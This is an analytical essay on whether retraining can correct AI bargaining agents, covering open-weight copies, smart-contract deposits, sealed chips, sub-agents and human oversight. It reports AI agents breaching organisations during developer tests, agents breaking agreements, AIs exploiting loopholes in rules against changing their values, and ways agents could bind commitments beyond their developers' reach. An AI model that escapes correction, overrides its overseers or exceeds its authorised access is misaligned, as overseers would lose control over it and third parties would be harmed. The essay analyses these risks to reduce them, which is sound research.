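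The Commission can make these requests only to providers, and a person who simply runs a downloaded copy is not one. Somebody who alters the model might be. The Commission's guidelines generally presume that a modification creates new provider duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold. The blog's contributors also say they have seen fine-tuning with fairly small datasets rapidly change what an open-weight model can do. Somebody who wanted a more threatening bargainer could presumably train one with as few examples as Chen and colleagues' agent used to improve a Claude model, and stay far below the threshold.

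According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and it steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. The developer's last good opportunity to catch a bargaining fault is therefore testing before it publishes the weights, and tests for such faults are still at an early stage.

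A government can do much more about a hosted model than about one whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a new filter. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have closed Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running. Perez examined 40 governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven.

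A developer also can't change a stolen copy of its model, which keeps whatever bargaining disposition the model had when it was stolen. The thief has reason to hide the copy, so the developer may not know that it exists, and outside researchers can't examine it for faults as they can a published one. A developer that preserves the weights of its retired models, as Anthropic has promised to do, has to protect them from theft for as long as it stores them.

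### Are old copies soon outclassed?

People who trust in retraining can answer that nobody needs to correct an old copy, because better models will soon overtake it. One way to judge this is by how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay private. Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one capabilities index, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

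*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the lag in days. For each open release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

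| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

The real gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions, though, that private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

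Even if the gap were twice as large, it would be shorter than the 12 to 17 months for which older GPT and Claude versions stay available. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's longer exercises, and Anthropic plans to serve Opus 4.5 until January 2027. A business satisfied with Opus 4.5 therefore has no pressing reason to consider GLM-5.2 obsolete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. If they are right, most of the open-weight copies that could cause trouble in negotiations have appeared since mid-2026.

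A downloaded copy doesn't improve, so it falls further behind with every new release, and many users switch to newer models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But download counts don't show when people stop running a model, and a copy built into a company's purchasing software may stay there until the company replaces the software.

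A defender of the objection could also reply that anyone who holds a copy can retrain it. The retraining itself is cheap, at least for small models like those that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired. But each holder would separately have to notice the fault and want to remove it, just as a developer would. If each of the 146 people who adapted granite-3.1 had a 90% chance of making the repair, about 15 faulty versions would remain on average. If their decisions were also independent, the chance that all 146 made the repair would be about one in five million.

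Hosting companies could make correction more likely. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many customers run them through a hosting company, which could replace the old version with a corrected one. Perez proposes giving authorities emergency power to order interruptions at hosting companies. A single order could stop many copies, but not those running on their owners' machines.

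### When a weaker copy still matters

A weaker agent usually gets worse terms when it haggles, as the smaller model did in Anthropic's staff market. Skill matters less in a standoff, because refusing an offer takes little of it. Suppose an old copy holds the release code for a shipment of medicine that B needs by Friday, and B's payoff is 40 if it accepts the copy's terms and 10 if the talks collapse. B's best choice depends on what the owner has put under the copy's control, not on how capable the copy is.

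A model that has fallen behind can also be useful against newer systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That case concerns security rather than bargaining, and the model had the help of a human security team and the defender's own access.

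Weaker copies also tend to be cheap to run, so greater numbers can make up for their weakness. AISI estimated that a test in which a model processes 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One run with Opus therefore costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The damage stubborn copies do depends on their share of the market. In the earlier example of deals worth £100, hard agents get £70 from soft ones, but half of the deals between two hard agents collapse. If a developer softens all the copies it can reach and 10% of the agents in the market stay hard, two hard agents meet in 1% of negotiations, and 0.5% of all deals collapse. If 40% stay hard, 8% of deals collapse. A small remnant does little harm overall, which supports the objection.

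The remaining group of hard agents may not stay small, though. When 10% of agents are hard, a hard agent earns its owner an average of £65.50 per deal and a soft one earns £48. Owners of hard copies therefore have no reason to retrain them, and other people have a reason to download one. If a developer withdraws a profitable hard bargainer from its own service, customers may have nowhere else to get it, but a published one remains available as long as somebody passes on the files.

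Old copies can also affect negotiations they take no part in, because the other side may not know which version it is facing. Suppose that A's agent in the game over computing capacity is one of many copies, and that uncorrected copies never give way. B then does best to stand firm if the developer has corrected more than 60% of the copies. If none are corrected, B accepts 40 and no talks collapse. If 70% are corrected, those copies still open with a demand for 60 but give way when B refuses. B does best to stand firm against every copy, and 30% of talks collapse, so partial correction is worse here than none. If B could verify which version it was facing, it would stand firm against the corrected copies and accept 40 from the others, and all talks would end in agreement. Developers who want retraining to reduce conflict therefore have a reason to let outsiders check an agent's version.

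### What stays when the model under an agent changes

Even when a developer can replace a model everywhere, other parts of an agent may remain unchanged. Perez describes agentic systems as assemblages of language models, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to buy surgical gloves, and on 10 March the developer replaces the underlying model with one that no longer issues ultimatums. The agent still has standing instructions from the hospital never to pay more than last year. Its memory contains a note, written by the old model, that a certain supplier gives in after two refusals. The agent can still place orders through the hospital's purchasing system. Three sub-agents that the old model started are still negotiating with smaller suppliers. One supplier has until 20 March to answer an ultimatum that the old model sent on 9 March.

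| Part of the agent | What happens to it when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Tendencies learned in training | The new model's tendencies replace them |
| Standing instructions | The text stays the same, though the new model may interpret it differently |
| Memory and past messages | They stay, and the new model treats them as the agent's own record |
| Credentials and spending limits | They stay until the customer or the outside service cancels them |
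| Sub-agents | Those that call an older version, or another company's model, continue as before |
| Offers and ultimatums already sent | They stay open until they expire or somebody withdraws them |

Replacing the model can by itself change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In the market built by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 resisted most of the tricks that had fooled GPT-4o. But a new model that reads a long record of refusals may well keep refusing, because it takes the record as a guide to how the agent negotiates. Researchers could measure the record's effect by replacing the model halfway through a negotiation, once with the record and once without it.

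The developer or the customer could clear the memory, but the agent would then forget its promises as well as its threats. If the old model had told a supplier the hospital would pay early in return for a lower price, the new one might refuse to, and the supplier would reasonably think the hospital had broken its word. A person could instead go through the open offers and decide which to keep. Withdrawing the ultimatum of 9 March might still weaken the hospital's bargaining position, since the supplier may expect the next ultimatum to be empty too. Any contract the old model has already signed is a separate problem (*What if the commitment is held outside the model?*).

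Lawmakers have paid little attention to these details. None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies how people should coordinate an interruption, what they must preserve, and when the system may start again. A rule for bargaining agents would need to require people to keep at least the record of open offers, so that whoever takes over knows what the agent has proposed on its owner's behalf.

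### Who can stop the agent?

A developer that runs the whole agent on its own servers holds the instructions, memory and logs as well as the model. It can change them all together and look up which offers are open. It can't cancel a credential that an outside service has issued, but it can stop the agent from using that credential. For these agents, the objection is nearly as strong as it is for an ordinary chat service.

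With many business agents, the customer keeps the instructions, memory and credentials on its own systems, and its program calls a hosted model through the API. The developer can retire that model, filter its answers or refuse to serve the customer, but it usually can't see that a sub-agent is waiting for a reply or that a deadline falls on 20 March. If Amazon or Google runs the model on its own platform, the developer may also need that company's cooperation. A customer that dislikes a correction can connect its agent to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. The hospital's hard instructions and the notes about weak suppliers would then pass to a model the original developer has never tested.

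Some agents have no one responsible for them. The employee who set one up may have left, or the company may have gone bankrupt while its agent still had access to an account. An agent that depends on a hosted model stops when the developer cuts off the account or the money runs out. An agent that runs on an open-weight copy doesn't depend on the developer, so it keeps running until someone finds the machine and switches it off. Agents that actively resist being stopped are covered separately (*What if people lose control over retraining?*).

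Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories classified about 1,400 incidents, and Perez kept 1,213 for the analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, people facing informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while those facing harms from agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. The figures cover only incidents that people reported as harmful, so they are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, but they make it hard to assume that someone will step in.

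### How long it takes to find out

A developer may also learn what its agents have done only after others have noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test inside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents on 20 July. The first accounts described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its goal. On 26 August, OpenAI and outside investigators corrected this, reporting that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. For more than six weeks after the attack began, OpenAI therefore had an incomplete picture of the behaviour it needed to correct.

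Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic may have known about some of this before it was disclosed.

These incidents happened in tests that the developers were running. A customer's purchasing agent probably gets less attention from its developer. In nine days, an agent that makes ten offers an hour would make 2,160 offers, and the other side could accept or act on any of them before the developer started looking for a fix.

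In a negotiation, unlike a break-in, the other side normally knows who it is dealing with, so a supplier that receives a reckless ultimatum from the hospital's agent can phone the hospital. The delay is more likely to resemble the one at Hugging Face when an agent trades under a changing name or through several layers of sub-agents. After a meeting on the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more insight into how companies use AI systems internally. Mandatory reports would help other developers look for the same fault in their own agents, but they would do less for the company whose agent caused the harm, since it can only report what it has already noticed.

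## What if the commitment is held outside the model?

By the time a developer learns that its agent has been issuing reckless ultimatums, the agent may have signed contracts or locked up money to back them. Retraining can change how the model behaves later, but it doesn't undo those commitments. They also change the payoffs for any successor, so even a reasonable one may have to hold out as stubbornly as the agent it replaced.

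### A deposit behind a demand

In the earlier game, A and B divide 100 units of computing capacity. A's agent demands 60. A gets 40 if it gives way and 10 if the talks fail. A deposit with a bank was a weak way to back the demand, because the bank would later release A for a small payment. A smart contract can replace the bank, and B knows that A can't bargain with a program.

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted a standard for smart contracts through which one agent pays another for a job. The client deposits the money, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether to release the payment. Each role belongs to a wallet address, an account controlled by whoever holds its secret key. The standard is meant for ordinary purchases, but A's agent could use it to put money behind a demand:

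1. The agent opens a job. It names a charity as the provider, a small program as the evaluator and 30 June as the expiry date. The program reads a public register in which A and B must record how they divide the capacity. If A has accepted fewer than 60 units, anyone can call the program, and it marks the job as complete. It can't do anything else.
2. The agent deposits money worth 35 units. Until now it could have cancelled the job, but from here on it can't withdraw the money.
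3. The charity marks its "work" as submitted, because the standard allows an evaluator to release money only after that.
4. The agent shows B the job and the program's code.
5. If A accepts fewer than 60 units before 30 June, the charity calls the program and receives the deposit.
6. If A doesn't, anyone can trigger a refund to A's wallet once the expiry date arrives.

Suppose that on 1 June A's developer decides the agent is too stubborn and replaces it with a model that would accept 40 if there were no deposit. If the new model accepts 40, the charity collects the deposit and A is left with 5. If it refuses, A gets 10 and recovers the deposit at the end of the month. So the new model also refuses. If B has made the same arrangement, two moderate agents will let the talks collapse and each side will get 10.

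A deposit binds A only if it is large enough. If the talks' collapse leaves A with c, a deposit of d makes A hold out when c is greater than 40 − d, or in other words when:

d > 40 − c

With c at 10, any deposit above 30 is enough. But if the collapse would start a war in which A lost 1,000 units, the deposit would have to exceed 1,040. A's developer could forfeit a smaller one to avoid the war. This supports the objection, because commitments are hardest to back with a deposit in the disputes that matter most.

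A device that carries out the threat automatically doesn't have this limit, because nobody can get out of the commitment by giving up a deposit. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor by submitting programs to a central server. One program demands half no matter what, while the other demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if the first refuses.

The deposit also makes the commitment believable only if the capacity can't change hands without an entry in the register. A program on a blockchain can react only to information that reaches the blockchain, so A could accept a secret offer of 40 units from B, leave the register untouched and keep its deposit.

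### Who can change the code, and what happens when the model retires?

By default, nobody can change a smart contract once it is on a blockchain. According to *Part 3*, a Tezos training guide, anyone can keep running a contract's code forever unless its writers included an off-switch from the start.

Some smart contract developers use a proxy so that the rules can be changed later. According to *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, users deal with a proxy contract that stays the same but passes their requests to another contract, which holds the rules. An administrator changes the rules by pointing the proxy at a different contract.

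The sample code that Crapis and colleagues published with their standard allows this kind of upgrade. Whoever sets up the contract becomes its administrator and can replace its code while it holds other people's deposits. If A's own developer is the administrator, B has little reason to trust the deposit. If an independent company is the administrator, A's developer would have to persuade that company to replace the code.

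Upgradable contracts seem to be uncommon, and most seem never to be upgraded. Of the 44 million contracts in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024), about 3% were upgradable. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) covers 32,186 proxies on Ethereum, of which 583, or 1.81%, had ever switched to new code. These figures predate most AI agents with wallets, so contracts made by agents may differ.

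Retiring the model doesn't change the contract, which refers to wallet addresses, not models. If A passes the wallet's key to the new model, that model inherits the deposit and the reason to hold out. If the key is lost with the old agent, the refund goes to a wallet that nobody can open.

Retraining can affect the contract if a model acts as the evaluator. The developer could change how the model judges a job, or retire it and leave the job without a judge. In a forum thread about the standard, also titled *ERC-8183*, someone with experience of evaluating such jobs points out that if the evaluator goes offline, submitted jobs are stuck until they expire. The suggested remedy is for the evaluator to post its verdict to a smart contract, so that anybody can carry it out later. The payment would then depend less on the model and be harder for the developer to correct.

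*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared agreements carried out by code with agreements that depend on a model's judgement. Two agents had to cross a board by paying coloured chips, and could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. In one version, a program carried out the promised transfers automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another, a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. The study found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved, although each model played only against a copy of itself.

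The judge stayed the same throughout. If a developer replaced the judge between the agreement and the move, the same words might lead to a different ruling. Agents that want to be sure of what they have agreed to therefore have a reason to prefer code, which retraining can't change.

### Contracts, sealed chips and successors

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent from the previous section signs a two-year contract to buy a minimum number of gloves each month. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Retraining the agent the next day doesn't release the hospital. But the hospital can usually get out by paying, either in a renegotiation with the supplier or as damages for breaking the contract.

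Companies may rely more on such contracts as they learn how unreliable their agents' own promises are. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current language-model agents broke agreements when it suited them. Telling them not to, or giving them the prospect of repeated dealings, reduced the problem but often made the agreements much less valuable. The study concludes that an economy of agents will need real institutional incentives. In *CoopEval* (2026), agents in social dilemmas propose contracts and vote to choose one. If such arrangements become common, more of an agent's commitments will be held outside its weights.

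Sealed hardware is another way to hold a commitment. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it, and the chip can produce a signed statement of which program is running. A could put the key to its wallet in such an area, with a program that won't sign any deal below 60. A's developer could replace the agent outside but couldn't get the key. Switching the machine off would stop the program but leave the money out of reach. Cloud companies already rent out such machines, mostly to protect data and keys. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the protection, so an opponent may not fully trust it.

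An agent can also bind itself through a sub-agent. It instructs the sub-agent to accept nothing below 60 and to ignore later messages, and lets B read those instructions. DiGiovanni mentions sub-agents bound to auditable instructions as a credible commitment that future AIs might be able to make. Agents already delegate to sub-agents, but the operator can normally edit the instructions or stop the sub-agent. For the commitment to hold, the sub-agent would have to run somewhere the operator can't interfere, and B would have to believe that it will follow its instructions, which today's models don't always do.

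| Commitment device | Who can undo it? | What happens when the model retires? | In use now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Nobody, unless its writers included an administrator or off-switch | The contract runs until it expires | Yes, mainly for small payments |
| Ordinary contract | Both parties together, or one party that pays damages | The company still has to perform | Yes |
| Program on a sealed chip | Nobody can edit it, but the owner can cut the power | The program continues | Yes, mainly to protect data and keys |
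| Sub-agent with auditable instructions | Whoever controls its instructions and server | It continues if it has its own copy of a model or calls a different one | Sub-agents are common, but their operators can usually stop them |

### What agents can bind today

Most of the evidence about agents with money concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar. A developer puts money in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it without anyone approving each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase helped start. More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents.

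Even these totals overstate the activity. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, such as a wallet paying itself, and another 64% were within groups of linked wallets. At most $20.3 million was genuine, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service they could name.

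A payment of a few cents is final, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does next. To see what else agents do on blockchains, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, sampled 605 wallets linked to agent services and found 87,359 successful transactions between January and August 2026. About 9% were token approvals, which let another address take money from the wallet later. An approval is a small commitment, and the wallet holder can normally cancel it. Jin and colleagues couldn't identify the operation in 52% of the transactions, and an outsider trying to find out which commitments an agent had made would often have the same difficulty.

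The escrow standard is new. A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread, who runs what another contributor calls the first production deployment, recommends keeping less than $100 in each wallet until outside experts have checked the code. A permanent mistake of that size is trivial, which supports the objection for now. But users are choosing to keep the stakes low, since the sample code sets no practical upper limit on a deposit.

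Agents are also starting to spend sooner. Chainalysis found that in late 2025 the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the gap had fallen to 18 minutes. Developers therefore have less time to notice a problem before an agent does something irreversible with the money.

### Binding in small steps

An agent can commit itself in stages. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource in two phases, before and after a time T. Each eventually commits to a program, a bargaining procedure that can take the other's program into account. Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise to accepting no less than half and fighting if they disagree. T is the first moment when both know which single program each has chosen. After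 T, they report their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They then either divide the resource or end up with incompatible demands.

The AIs make most of their binding commitments before T. At any point in this phase, each AI can commit to a restriction on the program it will use, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing better ways to commit. The restriction can be indirect. For example, Alice might delegate her remaining choices, including the choice of program, to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.

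Suppose A and B again have 100 units to divide. In January, each publishes a rule that it will accept no less than 40, so any division from 40–60 to 60–40 is possible. In March, A hands its negotiations to a sub-agent that accepts no less than 50, which still allows a 50–50 split. In April, before learning of A's sub-agent, B puts down a deposit that it will lose if it accepts less than 55. The two minimums now add up to 105, although neither side has stated a final demand.

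The model leaves out human developers, but they could intervene by retraining their agents. In February, A's developer could have trained its agent to accept 40 or more. In May, the same training would have no effect on the sub-agent or on B's deposit. Each partial commitment leaves less for retraining to change, but none of them looks like the moment of lock-in, so a developer that watches only for final demands would start looking too late.

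If Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it, Bob might meanwhile bind himself to a high demand to influence her. Alice may also close her information channel so that his commitment can't influence her, which gives him less reason to make it. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and each may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

The order of commitments also affects which repairs will work. DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands while it still cares about the threatened goal has a reason to keep them moderate. If it expects future threats to target something else, it can demand more, so an opponent may refuse to cooperate with the arrangement. Training a surrogate goal into an agent whose demands are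 already fixed may therefore come too late, even if the training works perfectly.

### How the risk adds up

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often agents make irrevocable commitments of a dangerous kind. Suppose they do so at a steady rate of r a month, independently of one another. The chance of at least one such commitment in t months is:

1 − exp(−rt)

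Let r be 0.05, or one commitment every 20 months on average. The chance of at least one commitment during a three-month model generation is 14%. If the next seven generations have the same rate, the chance over all eight is 70%. If the rate instead halves with each generation, the chance over all eight is 26%.

Retraining greatly reduces the total here, but can't bring it below the 14% from the first generation. Permanently halving the rate would also bring the total to just under 26%, because the first generation accounts for half of all the exposure. A developer therefore gains most from acting early. If customers keep using the first model at the same rate for 12 months, as they can with many hosted models, its contribution alone rises from 14% to 45%.

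Not every irrevocable commitment does harm. If only one in ten clashes with somebody else's, the rate of harmful commitments is 0.005 a month, and the chance of at least one clash over eight equally bad generations falls from 70% to about 11%. But the rate could rise as agents get larger budgets and more ways to bind themselves, even if each model is better behaved than the last.

### Making commitments easier to correct

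The simplest safeguard is to require a person's signature before an agent commits to anything important. This needn't slow down everyday business. Even a rule that covered every payment above 10 cents would have exempted more than 87% of the x402 payments. Commitments would lose little credibility, since a contract signed by a person binds the company at least as firmly as one signed by software. But waiting for approval can put a company at a disadvantage. If B's agent needs no signature, it can commit to 60 while A's agent waits, leaving A with 40. A company may therefore be reluctant to adopt the rule unless its rivals do too.

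A smart contract can enforce a spending limit without a person's involvement. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents acting under a mandate from their owner. The limits are designed to contain losses if someone steals an agent's key, but they also restrict how much an agent can deposit to back a threat. In the game above, a deposit of 30 or less doesn't make A hold out, so a limit of 30 would remove the threat. The same limit would prevent the agent from guaranteeing a larger purchase. It wouldn't prevent commitments that need no deposit, such as an exclusive supply contract or control over a release code.

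Upgradable code lets someone correct the commitment itself, and how much credibility the commitment loses depends on which changes are possible. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) recommends limiting what the owner can alter. In its example, a contract promises to double investors' money, and the owner may raise the multiplier but not lower it. A promise stays as believable as before if it can only change in the other side's favour. The same flexibility weakens a threat, because if A can lower its demand, B has a reason to wait until A does.

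Another option is to allow upgrades only if both sides agree. As with the bank's guarantee, this keeps promises believable but makes A's threat ineffective, because both sides would want to cancel the deposit once B had stood firm. Mutual consent would also let two agents out of a clash they had committed themselves to, if both contracts allowed for it from the start.

Expiry dates fit the objection's logic best, because the current model has to decide whether to renew each commitment when it expires. Each generation therefore gets a chance to drop commitments made by an earlier one. Crapis and colleagues make an expiry date compulsory in their standard, and no additional code can block the refund after expiry. In the illustration above, the chance that at least one dangerous commitment is in force after two years is 70% if commitments last forever and about 5% if they all expire after a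 month.

An opponent can wait for a commitment to expire, though. Suppose B loses 5 units for each month of delay, and A will accept 40 once it has its deposit back. B gets 40 if it concedes now, or 60 minus its losses from delay if it waits, so waiting is better if the commitment expires in less than four months. A threat with a short expiry date is therefore credible only in an urgent dispute. An expiry date barely weakens a promise if it falls after the delivery date. Very short periods also cause problems, and the developer who made the $100 recommendation suggests that wallets refuse to fund jobs that expire within a day. An expiry date also offers no protection against a threat that is carried out before it.

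The "boomerang" proposal would instead delay when commitments become binding. Everyone would make their commitments through one shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body. Each commitment would stay tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ended, its maker would submit a final decision to keep or withdraw it, coded so that nobody could read it until later. This decision could depend on the decisions of those who had committed earlier, but not on the decisions of those who committed later.

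In the game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. If both commitments bind at once, they crash. If the commitments are instead tentative for one minute, Bob learns that Alice was first and submits a decision to withdraw only if she keeps her commitment. He can't do better by insisting, because Alice can't read his decision before she makes her own. If she keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he gains 10 whether or not he insisted.

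They could do even better if another rule let Alice make her decision depend on a later offer. Bob could then propose that they both stop and that he admit defeat and pay her 1. Alice would gain 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20.

A tentative period would also give developers time to find and withdraw dangerous commitments. If it lasted 30 days and developers withdrew 80% of them in that time, the rate in the illustration would fall from 0.05 to 0.01 a month, and the chance of at least one over two years would drop from 70% to 21%. The drawback is that no party could make a firm promise or threat in a dispute that ended within 30 days, so small purchases would need an exemption. After the period, a commitment would be as credible as any other.

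The main weakness is that the rules apply only to commitments made through the shared system. An agent that could bind itself at once with a sealed chip or a private contract would have an advantage over those that waited. It could also pay an intermediary to submit its coded decision and then publicly announce the decision, which would make the commitment credible before the period ended. To discourage this, most of the important parties would have to use the system and penalise those who bypassed it. They may be more willing to agree to that before anyone knows who will be best at binding themselves, since a party that already had the advantage would have little reason to give it up.

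## What if people lose control over retraining?

A waiting period before commitments become binding helps only if someone can use it. The same is true of a developer's other ways of correcting a bad bargaining disposition, from editing a prompt to training a successor. Premise 6 of the objection is that developers keep the power to make these corrections. They could lose it if they die or lose contact with the system, if they come to approve whatever AI systems recommend, or if a system stops them from changing it. The power could also pass to somebody who likes the disposition as it is.

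### When an AI asks its overseer first

In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*, a post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider a hopeful case in which developers have built intent-aligned AIs, which try to do what their overseers want. Such an AI should check that it has understood its overseer before it does anything irreversible, such as starting a destructive conflict. The post is about conflicts that the overseer, on reflection, would not have endorsed when the AI was deployed. For intent-aligned AIs to end up in one, an AI must lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants, and asking the overseer must also fail to prevent the conflict.

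An AI may misjudge how bad its overseer thinks a particular war would be. It may also misjudge how the overseer would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Asking may not help with that, because many overseers will never have considered the question.

An AI can't ask its overseer if the overseer is dead or out of contact. To reduce this risk, a developer can appoint several overseers in different places. If three overseers are each unreachable 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three are unreachable about 0.01% of the time. But a war could cut off all three at once, just when an AI would most need to ask.

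Speed is a more ordinary obstacle. If an agent makes 600 decisions a day and a person needs four minutes to review each one, reviewing them all takes 40 hours, or five full-time reviewers. If the agent refers only one decision in a hundred, one person can review them in 24 minutes. Volume is manageable, provided the agent can tell which decisions matter. Deadlines are harder. If the other side's offer lapses after one minute and a consultation takes twenty, an owner who insists on being asked will lose the deal, and will be tempted to let the agent decide alone.

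*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post, argues that AIs serving people with conflicting wishes would act too quickly for any existing human procedure to settle the conflicts, and that the conflicts would probably spiral out of control. It also argues that no AI could act as judge, because the people affected wouldn't all accept its authority. This seems too strong as a general claim, since two owners who both stand to lose from a clash have reason to agree in advance that large offers stay open for a day. The argument is stronger for rivals who each expect to gain from moving first, as in a commitment race.

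An overseer who is available and has plenty of time may still depend on AI advice. Suppose an AI misjudges its opponent in 10% of crises. An overseer with independent information who catches half of these mistakes reduces the rate to 5%. An overseer who learns about the crisis only from the same AI may catch none of them, leaving the rate at 10% even though a person has approved every decision. Clifton and his co-authors say research should try to prevent the corruption of AI-assisted thinking about bargaining. They suggest a manual for overseers, which might tell them to keep their AIs away from some kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

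### A rule against changing values

A rule that developers write to stay in control can also block a useful correction. DiGiovanni imagines a ban on AIs changing their values without approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the ban would stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals adopted when the AI can't check with humans, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment.

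Whether he is right depends on which AI is reading the clause. An AI that ignores its rules would change its values anyway, so the exception makes no difference to it. An AI that follows its rules in good faith will use the exception as intended. The danger comes from an AI that follows its rules literally while looking for loopholes. It might treat a broken connection as proof that nobody can be reached, or describe some other change it wants as a surrogate goal. An outsider might also cut the connection to make the AI's values changeable.

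Wrongful uses of the clause might be more common than rightful ones, because broken connections are more common than wars that kill every overseer. Even if they were ten times as common, the clause would be worth having if each wrongful use did less than a tenth as much harm as a rightful use does good. Developers could limit the harm by not leaving the AI to judge which surrogate goal to adopt or whether its overseers are gone. They could write the permitted goal in advance, have the overseers send a signed message every day, and let the clause apply only after, say, 60 days without one. The AI would also have to drop the goal if the overseers returned. However, the clause would then do nothing in a conflict that began and ended within those 60 days.

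A more basic problem with the clause is timing. A surrogate goal arguably has to be adopted before any other bargaining commitment, but an AI whose overseers have just died in a war between AIs has probably already made demands. The exception would therefore take effect when a surrogate goal is least likely to help.

It would be safer to settle the matter while the overseers are alive, and this may not require a change of values. DiGiovanni describes a policy for responding to surrogate threats, which he calls concession-equivalent. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that is bad for the threatener but doesn't harm what the target originally cares about, such as burning some of the threatener's own supplies. Under the policy, the target gives in to such a threat exactly as often as it would to an equally credible real threat that was slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

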